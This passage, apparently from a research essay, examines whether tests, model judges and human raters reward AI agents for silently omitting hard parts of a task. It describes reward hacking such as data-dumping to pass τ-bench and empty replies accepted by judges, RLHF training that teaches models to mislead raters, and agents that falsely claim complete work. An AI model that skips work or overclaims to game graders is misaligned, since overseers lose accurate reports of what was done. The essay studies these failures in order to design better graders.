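An agent can also easily satisfy rules about what it must not do by doing nothing. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 systems on 555 business tasks, such as handling payments and customer records. On 165 of the tasks, the grader checks for forbidden actions or for changes to protected records. The systems passed all of these checks in 91.2% of runs but met the full requirements in 66.8%. Nearly three-quarters of the failed runs had broken no prohibition. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a forbidden action may be absent either because the agent recognised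 and refused it or because the agent failed to act.

### Grading the reply instead of the system

Graders often read the agent's reply because it is easier to obtain than the state of a database. In CRM-Agent-Bench, a model judge sees the user's instruction and the agent's visible replies, while separate programs check the actions the agent took and the records it changed. A run succeeds only if it passes every check the task's designer specified.

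For four of the systems, Banerjee and colleagues compared this strict result with a grade based on the reply alone. Reply-only grading overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. Most of the difference came from 45 to 50 of the 555 tasks, in which the reply passed but the agent had not successfully carried out the required actions.

Not all of those tasks involved an agent claiming work it hadn't done. An action check also fails if the agent tries the right action and the system rejects it. And 153 of the 555 tasks have no requirement for the reply, so a reply-only grade can't fail them. The 10.5 to 11.0 points therefore include both misleading replies and tasks where the reply wasn't checked.

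A grader that checks the reply can also pass an agent that did none of the work of finding an answer. Some τ-bench tasks count as correct if the reply contains a certain piece of text from the database. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that printed all the data, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. They also found that on some tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the model judge accepted an empty reply as correct.

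### What a complete test suite can do

Automated grading does not have to reward omissions. If a hidden set of tests covers every requirement, and each test fails on the untouched program, an agent loses as many points for skipping a part as for getting it wrong, which removes the main reason to skip it. Tests are better suited to catching omissions than a human reader, who may lose track of a module when checking ten.

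On 529 of CRM-Agent-Bench's 555 tasks, the agent must successfully carry out at least one specified action, so an agent that did nothing could pass at most 26 tasks, or 4.7%. But the benchmark's designers still had to choose what to specify, and only 180 tasks check that a record ended up in the required state. Banerjee and colleagues describe an unspecified check as absent rather than passed, but either way it doesn't affect the score.

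Because the tests are hidden, an agent can't see in any single attempt which requirements have no test. Over many rounds of training, though, a model might still learn that, say, documentation rarely affects the score.

Adding more tests can make grading too strict. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken, and many had overly strict tests. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, and others enforced requirements that the agent could not reasonably have inferred. An agent could do everything it was asked and still fail. Such tests don't reward skipping work, because incomplete work would fail too, but they can give finished and unfinished work the same failing grade. This problem seems smaller on SWE-bench Verified. When maintainers reviewed rejected repairs for 27 of its tasks, METR found only one task where the tests had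 rejected a valid repair.

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is a common measure of a test suite and one that Zhu and colleagues recommend. It can mislead if the designer measures it on the agent's own program, because a missing feature has no lines to count and the program can still have full coverage. The designer can avoid this by measuring coverage on a complete reference solution.

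### An audit by removal

A designer can measure how a set of checks treats omissions without training a model. For the library migration, the audit would go as follows:

1. Submit the untouched program with an empty closing message. Any points it earns are points for doing nothing.
2. Submit the untouched program again with a message claiming that all ten modules now use the new library. If the score rises, the grader is paying for the claim.
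3. Submit a complete reference solution and confirm that it gets full marks.
4. Put the original module nine back into the reference solution, leave the other nine modules converted, and see whether the score falls. Repeat this for each module.
5. Put in a broken conversion of module nine instead and compare the two scores.

If the broken module loses points and the original one doesn't, the grader rewards skipping that module. Repeating the comparison across many parts and tasks gives estimates of d_e and d_o for the threshold formula. Software testers use a similar technique, mutation testing, in which they deliberately put faults into a program to check whether its tests detect them.

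The designer should restore the original module rather than delete it, because deleting it could crash the program and make the omission look easier to detect than it is. Even a restored module can break another part that depends on it, so it helps to check which assertion failed. Greenblatt's program would have failed this audit, because every existing test would still have passed with the old functions back in use.

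Benchmark designers rarely report even the first step. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that nine gave no result for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. The later steps take more work because someone has to build a reference solution and decide what counts as a part. They also can't reveal a requirement the designer never thought to list.

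## What model judges fail to notice

Finding missing work takes a model judge more effort than finding a mistake. The judge can read both the request and the deliverable, so it might notice an omission that a test suite's fixed assertions don't cover, such as module nine still using the old library.

A judge can find mistakes by checking whether each passage is right, but to find omissions it must first work out what the deliverable should contain and then look for each item.

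Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* by imagining a reviewer who can tell without error whether an item belongs on a list, but only for items the reviewer names. This reviewer can find every wrong entry by going down the list, but has to think of a missing entry before checking whether it belongs. Even this reviewer can't be sure the list is complete without knowing how long it should be or trying every possible item. The limit applies to people as well as models.

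Chen and colleagues then gave models lists of words that share a meaning, after adding two wrong words or removing two right ones, and asked for corrections. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the wrong words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. The larger Qwen2.5-72B restored 37.5%, mainly by suggesting many more words. It proposed an average of more than five unnecessary additions for each list that was already complete.

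Which words count as synonyms is debatable, so a repeat of the test used GPT-5.1 and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter", applied to 15 words that the model could see. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong entries and 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed removals on 64% of the correct lists and additions on 54%. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a detection rate of 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 could be due to chance.

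Reasoning helps when the model has a rule it can apply item by item. In a related task, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to list all the words that satisfied the rule. Letting it reason first raised its F1 score, which falls when a model misses an item or names a wrong one, from 0.67 to 0.98. "Every module that loads the old library" is such a rule, but a judge would have to draw up the list for "every error a user might run into" from its own knowledge.

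### Finding deletions with the original in view

A model can overlook deletions even when it has the complete original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked for the missing lines. The 4,302 examples were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. For comparison, three of the models also had to find lines inserted into poems and code changes at the same rate.

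| Task and model | F1 on poems (%) | F1 on code changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Find inserted lines, all three models | about 99.5 | 86.2 or higher |
| Find deleted lines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 35.7 |
| Find deleted lines, GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| Find deleted lines, Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 29.0 |

The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so they stood out from the poems and code around them. An agent's mistakes usually look more like the rest of its work, so the comparison probably overstates how much easier errors are to find than omissions. Even without that comparison, the scores for finding deletions are low. The best score on code changes, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on, was 40.0%. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that judges may miss gaps in nearly finished work.

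Fu and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text. At each position, the model compares a "query" with a "key" for every earlier position and takes most of its information from the closest matches. A deleted line has no position, so it has no key to match. When the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and the other two models improved even more.

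This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where to look and how many lines are missing, which would make the task easier for any reader. Even with markers, Claude scored only 64.9% on code changes.

These models are from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet top the ranking on the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, so the ranking is a poor guide to current models. A short program can also solve every example by comparing the two texts, so a judge that can run code need not rely on reading. But graders of agents' work rarely have a complete original to compare against.

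A later experiment suggests that a model can reach the right verdict without identifying what is missing. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) examines how DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 reason about logic problems, some of which lack a fact needed for the proof. In 91 cases where a model correctly answered "not provable", only 11% of the explanations named the missing fact.

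### Clinical notes with one planted defect

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison of how well model judges catch errors and omissions. It tested judges in medicine, where AI "scribes" draft clinical notes from recorded consultations and a model judge checks each note against the transcript for problems.

Fox and colleagues first listed the facts established in each consultation and used the list to correct and complete a reference note. They then planted one defect in a copy by removing, adding or altering a fact. This produced 500 pairs of clean and flawed notes. The main results use 495 of these pairs, 293 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content, based on 112 clean notes. Removing a fact completely was surprisingly difficult because clinical notes repeat information. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check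 that the fact was gone and the note still read naturally, and the researchers discarded the rest.

They built eight judges by combining three choices:

- The judge checks only whether the note's statements are accurate, or also whether anything important is missing.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It judges the note once, or eight times with the results averaged.

All eight used the same GPT-family model with reasoning turned off.

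The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The table shows four of the judges and how often each flagged a single note as defective.

| What the judge does | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
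|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks accuracy, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checks accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Checks accuracy and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Checks accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination overstates how well a judge can grade a single note. Suppose a judge gives one clean note 9 and its flawed version 8, and gives another clean note 7 and its flawed version 6. It has ordered both pairs correctly, so it scores 1.0. But no cut-off separates the clean notes from the flawed ones, because any cut-off that flags the flawed note scored 8 also flags the clean note scored 7. In practice a judge has no clean version to compare with, so the last two columns of the table matter most. Of the eight judges, any that flagged notes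 with omissions much more often than clean notes also flagged about a third of the clean notes.

Training is a partial exception. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a judge could reward complete work by scoring it even slightly above incomplete work, without any cut-off. Paired discrimination is therefore more relevant to training than to grading a single deliverable. It still gives an optimistic picture, because real attempts differ in many ways besides one deletion, and those other differences may affect the judge's score more than the missing work does.

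We can also use these results to roughly estimate the incentive to skip work. The simplest judge, which checked only accuracy, flagged 84% of notes with added or altered content. Suppose a judge of the library migration flagged a failed conversion 84% of the time, a skipped one 9.6% and a correct one 8.9%, and deducted one point per flag. Trying module nine would then score higher on average than skipping it only if the agent's chance of success was above about 99%.

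Fox and colleagues also tested a Gemini-family judge that scored both accuracy and completeness. It flagged 91% of notes with added or altered content, 20% of those with omissions and 2% of clean ones. This judge is much better at detecting omissions than the first, but at these rates the threshold would fall only to about 80%, so an agent with a 75% chance of success would still score better by skipping the work. The rates come from clinical facts and may be quite different for code.

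### Rewording, voting and optimisation

Telling the judges to check for completeness raised their paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average across the eight designs. They flagged more incomplete notes, but also more clean ones. Asking the judges eight times and averaging their answers added about 0.04.

Fox and colleagues also reworded the prompt for a judge that their company, Composo, uses in its own evaluation work. The original prompt included a statement that omissions were not errors, and the judge detected 16.4% of incomplete notes. Detection fell to 13.1% when they deleted that statement and rose to 25.6% when they explicitly told the judge to report important omissions. The judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes under all three wordings, so the improvement didn't come with more false alarms. Even with the best wording, though, it missed about three-quarters of the incomplete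 notes.

Next they used GEPA to try to improve the judges' prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a model rewrite it based on the mistakes, and keeps the versions that score better. In the main test, the best new prompt for an ordinary judge changed paired discrimination by only 0.004 on consultations GEPA had not used.

Letting the judge reason before answering helped more. For one of the eight designs, it raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 on a held-out set of 151 pairs. Reasoning barely helped a more elaborate prompt written by hand to catch omissions. Reasoning also improved detection of added and altered content, so the gap in detection between these defects and omissions didn't shrink. Only 20 pairs tested added and altered content.

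### Listing the facts and checking each one

The approach that partly worked was to replace "is anything missing?" with a series of presence checks, closed questions about whether one named item is in the result. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. A second pass removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest.
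3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present in the note, partly present or absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

Fox and colleagues found another version by accident. An early GEPA run had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt had scored poorly with reasoning turned off, when the judge had little room to write out a list, but it worked much better with reasoning turned on. They ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10.

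| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user gets | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

Both are clear improvements on the eight original judges, yet the better one still misses almost two-thirds of the incomplete notes.

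Having a list explains only part of the gain. When an ordinary judge received the pipeline's list but still gave one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. How the verdicts were combined also mattered. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average, so a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes in the held-out set. The rule about critical facts, applied to the same verdicts, caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

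The pipeline is a weak grader on its own because it looks for missing facts and often overlooks invented or altered ones. It flagged only 3 of the 20 held-out notes with invented or altered facts. An agent graded this way would do better to produce a faulty module nine than to leave it out, even if it were certain to fail. A designer would need to run a separate check for errors alongside the pipeline. The single prompt didn't have this problem, and its paired discrimination on added or altered content was 0.978.

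Both versions almost always missed the omission when a note left out the main statement of a fact but mentioned it elsewhere. For example, a note might leave a finding out of the examination section but refer to it in the diagnosis. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged 4. A check that searches the whole note for the fact will find the remaining mention and pass the note. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, that mention was under a different heading, so Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately.

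Incomplete work by an agent is harder to defend than such a note, which is arguably complete because a careful reader can still find the fact. If the agent also writes a migration guide that lists module nine as converted, a judge that looks for "module nine converted" anywhere in the deliverable may accept the guide's statement instead of opening the module, so the check has to specify where the work should be.

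### How far the clinical results can be trusted

Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. The pipeline works much like the procedure they used to create the benchmark, which could give it an unfair advantage. To test this, they tried a separate fact-checking method that shared none of the pipeline's prompts. Its paired discrimination on omissions was 0.817, well above the 0.634 of the best ordinary judge, so the benefit of checking facts one by one doesn't seem to depend on their particular prompts. However, the method was useless as a flagging rule, because it flagged 98.7% of clean notes. A physician who was one of the authors reviewed ten disputed notes and sided with the pipeline on all of them. The team has released the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' answers.

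The thresholds didn't carry over to real notes from three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of notes in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of those apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier review missed. After Fox and colleagues lowered the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the incomplete notes and 5.2% of the others. A team using such a judge would have to set the threshold again on its own material.

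Other research on medical text has mostly found similar results. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with clinicians on whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66 at ranking incomplete answers below complete ones, where 0.5 is chance. More detailed rubrics changed how strict the judges were but did not make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time.

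One study, by Hussain and colleagues (2026), found the opposite for replies from mental-health chatbots. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to the task and to the study's use of F1, which depends on how common each defect is. A judge can get a higher F1 on omissions simply because the sample contains more of them. The asymmetry may also not hold for all careful reviewers, since physicians in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as errors.

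### Judging agents' work

Omissions in an agent's work could be easier or harder to notice than omissions in a clinical note. A request to convert ten named modules already lists what the work should include, while a clinical judge has to extract that list from a conversation. An unconverted module is also a larger gap than one missing fact, and a judge with access to the files can search them for the old library. But many requests leave most of their requirements unstated, and a large software project is much longer than a clinical note.

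A judge may also lack the evidence it needs, as AutoRubric does when it can't open the delivered files. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends judges that can collect such evidence themselves, including database records and the results of running a program. In their study of overclaiming, Smyth and colleagues gave the judge a list of the files that had not fully reached the agent, so they didn't have to rely on it to find the gaps.

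Judges don't necessarily notice when this evidence is incomplete. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes software that left some of an agent's tool calls out of the record it passed to model judges. The missing calls changed the judges' answers, but the judges did not identify them as missing. The agent had made these calls, so this failure is different from overlooking unfinished work. It could lead a judge to penalise work the agent had done, which would further reduce the reward for trying.

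Noticing a defect also doesn't help if it doesn't affect the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that reviewed multi-turn transaction agents in production. The judge had scoring categories for user intent, brand tone of voice and personalisation, but none for errors in tracking the state of a transaction. It noticed missing confirmations or state errors 114 times and recorded 113 of them under tone of voice. In one set of 220 rounds, it wrote 125 notes about possible defects, but no round failed because the final verdict didn't use the notes. In the threshold formula, this judge's detection rate would be above zero but its deduction would be zero.

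Some graders deliberately deduct less for omissions than for errors. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests whether coding agents can clarify a client's requirements, and a model judge grades their answers about what the client wants. A correct answer earns 1, a partly correct answer with an important omission earns 0.5, and an answer that contradicts the requirement earns 0. Suppose an agent is sure of one part of an answer and unsure of another. Leaving out the unsure part earns 0.5, while including it earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Even with a judge that notices every omission, the agent should include that part only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. This scoring may be sensible for questions about requirements, where a confident mistake could misdirect the whole project. But a judge that missed half of the omissions would raise the threshold to 75%, because leaving the unsure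 part out would then earn 0.75 on average.

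## What human raters notice and what they blame

A person grading the library migration may deduct little or nothing for a skipped module nine, either because they don't notice that it still calls the old library or because they think leaving it alone was less serious than breaking it. In the threshold formula, overlooking the omission lowers d_o, the detection rate for omissions, and judging it mildly lowers L_o, the deduction.

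Scores alone can't show whether raters miss omissions or notice them but penalize them lightly, because the average penalty for an undisclosed omission is the chance that a rater notices it (d_o) times the points deducted (L_o). Suppose one rater catches 90% of errors but only 45% of omissions, and deducts a point for each. Another catches 90% of both, but deducts a full point for an error and half a point for an omission. Silently skipping a module loses 0.45 points on average with either rater, and attempting it scores higher on average only if the chance of success is above 50%.

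Both raters deduct an average of 0.45 points when the agent keeps quiet about the gap. If the agent admits it, the inattentive rater deducts a full point and the lenient one deducts 0.5. Keeping quiet therefore gains the agent an average of 0.55 points with the inattentive rater, but only 0.05 with the lenient one.

### Why absences are hard to notice

People and animals learn more easily from a feature that is present than from one that is absent, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Pigeons easily learn to respond when an added mark signals a reward. When the mark signals that no reward is coming, they usually keep responding whether or not it is there, even after long training.

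Tufts University's *Concepts* describes a classroom version in which students see pairs of number stimuli, choose the "correct" one and get immediate feedback. The vast majority work out the rule within ten trials when a particular feature marks the correct choice, but almost nobody does within 20 when the feature's absence marks it. This is a teaching demonstration, but *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature* (McCann, Dykeman and colleagues, 1986) reports a difference in the same direction for adults using cards of letters. The effect doesn't always appear. In two experiments with young children, most of those given the supposedly harder task, where the feature's absence marks the correct choice, made no errors.

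These experiments measure how quickly people learn a rule, not how well they spot defects, so they are most relevant to raters who learn from experience what poor work looks like. Such raters soon learn to treat a crash as a warning sign, but may take longer to learn this about a missing module.

A closer parallel from consumer research is omission neglect, the tendency to judge a product on the information provided without allowing for what is missing. Christopher Hsee's *Less Is Better* (1998) reports an experiment that fits this pattern, in which people were asked what they would pay for a set of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken, so it had seven more intact pieces.

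| | 24 intact pieces | 40 pieces, 9 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer from people who saw only that set | $33 | $23 |
| Average offer from people who saw both | $30 | $32 |

People who saw only the smaller set had nothing to remind them of cups and saucers, while those who saw the larger set could easily see the broken pieces. Raters could likewise favor an agent that delivers eight working modules over one that delivers ten, two of them broken. The comparison is imperfect because a broken module can stop the whole program, while a broken saucer doesn't damage the plates.

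### How often reviewers catch omissions

The best evidence that people are no worse at catching omissions than objective errors comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to review AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted defects. Fox and colleagues, who collected the published human figures to compare with their model judges, report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

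Raters catch both omissions and errors at low rates, but the incentive to skip depends mainly on the difference between those rates. If a rater catches 30% of each and deducts the same amount for both, and effort carries no penalty, an agent that tries will score at least as well on average as one that skips, whatever its chance of success. If the true rates were at opposite ends of that range, 25% for omissions and 33% for errors, trying would still score better on average whenever the agent had more than about a 25% chance of success.

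Low detection rates still do some harm. A 0.05-point penalty for effort raises the threshold from 0 to about 17% when the rater catches 30% of defects, but only to about 6% when the rater catches 90%. A low detection rate also gives the agent more reason not to disclose a gap.

Fox and colleagues found two other human detection rates for omissions. The three come from very different tasks:

| Reviewers | What was missing | Share caught |
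|---|---|---|
| Physicians reviewing draft messages (Biro and colleagues) | Planted omissions | About 25–33% |
| Clinicians with the source document beside them (Bedi and colleagues) | Information from the source | 50.4% |
| Twelve radiologists (Shen and colleagues) | Words whose absence showed in the text itself | 42–92%, average 61.8% |

The radiologists had the easiest task, because a missing word often makes a sentence look wrong even without outside information. The clinicians' figure is probably optimistic for everyday review, where people may not have the source open. Of the three, only the study by Biro and colleagues gives a corresponding rate for errors, so the evidence that people catch errors and omissions equally well comes from one study of one kind of document. A physician reading a short message may also know what a good reply contains, while someone reviewing a migration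 of ten or two hundred modules has more to keep track of.

Raters can do much worse if they see only the agent's report. In the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, the final response from an incomplete review usually gave no sign that files had been left out. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

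### Whether people forgive a gap they have noticed

In a five-country study that Fox and colleagues describe, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have overlooked problems, or read the same passages and decided that nothing was seriously wrong. In another study, ten clinicians reviewed defects that an automated judge had already flagged, which made them much easier to notice. The clinicians still agreed only weakly on whether the defects were real, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

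Psychologists have studied leniency toward inaction mainly as a moral question. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by doing something more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about a vaccine that would protect children from a deadly flu but could kill a few of them. Many were reluctant to vaccinate even when the vaccine would cause far fewer deaths than the flu. Other researchers have since disputed how common this is in vaccination decisions. The difference in moral judgement has held up better. In 2020, Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated a 1991 experiment with a preregistered design, and participants again judged harmful actions to be more immoral than harmful omissions.

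People also seem to anticipate this leniency. In *The Omission Strategy* (2011), DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban ran a game in which participants could take another player's money or let a timer run out, which also left that player worse off. More participants let the timer run out when a third person could punish them. An agent whose grader deducts less for skipping work has a similar incentive, though the experiment tested people, not trained models.

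A companion paper, *The Omission Effect in Moral Cognition* (DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban, 2011), proposes that people condemn omissions less because omissions leave little evidence that anyone made a choice. Participants judged a character who pressed a button that did nothing, rather than rescue someone, as harshly as one who had caused the death directly. If the same applies to raters, they should blame an agent more when they see a trajectory in which it opens module nine, calls it risky and moves on than when they see only the identical deliverable. Nobody seems to have tested this on raters of agents' work.

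It is also unclear how far moral judgements about death and theft apply to someone marking a spreadsheet. The available evidence on ratings of AI output suggests that raters penalise omissions more than factual errors, at least when the whole answer is missing. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5. They then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

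That estimate combines whether raters noticed an error with how harshly they judged it, because the people giving overall scores may have missed some factual errors. Crowdworkers found refusals easy to identify, with an agreement score of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for factual errors. Refusals are also obvious omissions, but none of the ten error types covered an otherwise correct answer that left out a step. The results therefore provide little evidence about partial omissions, the kind an agent can benefit from.

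How much a rater deducts for an omission can also depend on whether they work out what it affects. To help validate their pipeline, Fox and colleagues had a physician on their team grade the importance of 24 facts from consultations, which took less than eight minutes. The pipeline had found ten of these facts missing from a note and graded them as critical. The physician called only one of the ten critical without seeing those grades, then raised five more to critical after seeing the pipeline's reasoning. One of the five was a cough that seemed minor on its own but, together with findings in the patient's calf, suggested a blood clot in the lung.

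The physician may have deferred somewhat to the pipeline's grades, and the exercise did not compare omissions with errors. But it suggests that a hurried rater can notice a missing item and still deduct too little for it.

### Confident answers and hidden errors

Raters' weaknesses do not all encourage omission. Some make errors harder to see, which encourages an agent to attempt the hard part and bluff.

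Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either assertively or cautiously. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, and they underestimated it more when answers were assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, although better answers may simply sound more confident.

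If assertive wording cut the detection rate for errors from 90% to 45% and left the rate for omissions at 30%, the chance of success above which an agent should attempt the work would fall from 67% to 33%. An agent that could write convincingly would then gain by attempting some work that a less convincing writer should skip. Assertive wording in the closing message could also hide omissions, and the threshold would then fall by less or not at all.

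In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined whether training makes answers more convincing without making them more correct. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

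| Task and training reward | Rise in share of answers approved | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. The programming result most resembles leaving work out. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, incorrect programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only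 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. A program that handles only the simple inputs has in effect left out the hard part, which the raters' few tests didn't cover.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the question-answering results. They inspected the code and found that the training program cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received no passage. Neither the model being trained nor the reward model could identify the right answers, so training could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When the researchers supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setting they reran.

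Their ICLR Blogposts article says the original model exploited its reward entirely because of the missing text, but one of their own tests casts doubt on this. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. The full passages therefore explain the gain in accuracy, while the change of model or prompting may explain why the exploitation stopped. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

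*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who defended withholding the passage from the reward model as a realistic imitation of people who don't have time to check a long reference. The critics were less doubtful about the programming result. Training had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment, but the critics would have been somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming experiment is therefore the stronger evidence that a model can learn to satisfy the few checks a hurried rater makes.

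### Comparing two attempts

Participants in Hsee's dinnerware study valued the larger set more only when they saw both sets. Similarly, a rater who sees two migrations side by side can check one against the other. If only one converts module nine, the rater may ask what happened to it in the other.

Researchers often ask raters to compare outputs for reasons other than helping them notice missing work. Hosking and colleagues showed raters two outputs at a time because earlier work had found that people agree more when they see several outputs for the same request. They considered five outputs too many to read carefully. The experts in OpenAI's GDPval also ranked deliverables against each other. Neither study measured whether the comparison helped raters notice missing work.

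Comparing two attempts should help raters less as skipping becomes more common. If each attempt has a 50% chance of leaving out module nine, half of all pairs contain one attempt that includes it and one that doesn't. If the chance rises to 90%, only 18% of pairs do, and in 81% both attempts have the same gap, so comparing them doesn't reveal that anything is missing. Including an example from a person or a different model would avoid this, provided that the example is complete.

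### Longer answers

A preference for longer answers should discourage omission, because leaving out part of the work usually makes the result shorter. The preference can outweigh mistakes. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. That study's researchers attributed this to a wordy, chatty style.

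Their own experiment with cautious answers suggests something similar. These answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. Experts counted fewer factual errors in them than in ordinary answers, but crowdworkers marked more. The cautious tone may explain this better than the length, but either way, saying less didn't help the models with these raters.

However, an agent can make its answer longer without doing more of the work. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier model that learned from people's votes on a question-and-answer site to write longer but lower-quality answers. An agent assigned ten modules could skip the ninth and write two pages about the rest. A preference for length discourages this omission only if padding is harder to produce than the missing work, which is rarely true for a language model.

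### Time limits

Checking that nothing is missing takes longer than noticing a visible error. Suppose a rater has five minutes and needs one minute to open each of the ten modules. If they choose modules at random, they have a 50% chance of opening module nine and seeing that it is unconverted. If a failed conversion crashes the program, they can discover it in one minute by running the program. When raters catch all such crashes but only half of omissions, trying improves the agent's expected grade only if its chance of success is above 50%. With ten minutes, the rater could open every module, and the threshold would fall to zero.

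Time pressure favours omission when raters can notice errors without searching but have to search for gaps. But if a failed conversion doesn't crash anything, the rater has to open module nine to find out whether the conversion failed or was skipped. A shorter time limit then lowers both detection rates together and creates no extra reason to skip.

The raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues seem to have been short of time. Those answering questions used their full three minutes, and those judging programs spent an average of about nine of their ten. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540) and still made more mistakes. But the study didn't vary the time limit, so it can't show how much more they would have caught with an extra hour. The GDPval experts, who averaged over an hour per comparison, had far more time to look for missing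 work than someone who spends a minute choosing between two chatbot answers.

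## Do trained agents drop the parts they are likely to fail?

Tests, model judges and human raters can all reward an agent for leaving hard work out, but that doesn't show that training has taught agents to leave it out. Most of the evidence comes from people who watched agents at work, and the behavior they saw could have several causes.

### What people have seen agents do

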